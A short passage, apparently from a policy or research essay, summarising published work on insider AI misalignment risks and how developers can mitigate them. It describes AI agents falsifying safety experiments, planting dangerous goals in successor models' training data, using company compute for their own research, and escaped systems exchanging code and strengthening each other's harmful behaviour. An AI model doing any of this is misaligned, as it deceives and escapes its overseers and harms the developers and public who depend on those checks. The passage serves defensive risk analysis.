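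Some of the most serious misalignment risks arise inside the company and don't depend on customers. Clymer and colleagues describe AI agents that falsify safety experiments, put dangerous goals into the training data of later models, or use the company's computers for their own research. They recommend that developers understand how their systems are trained and tested even when AI does most of the work, and that they monitor large uses of computing power. A developer can do both without waiting for its competitors. It should start early, because Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

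Rivals' models can still undo part of this work. Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped systems might exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour, so together they could be more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. A careful developer can reduce that danger by sharing alignment methods and warning others about faults it finds, but its competitors decide whether to use the methods or respond to the warnings.
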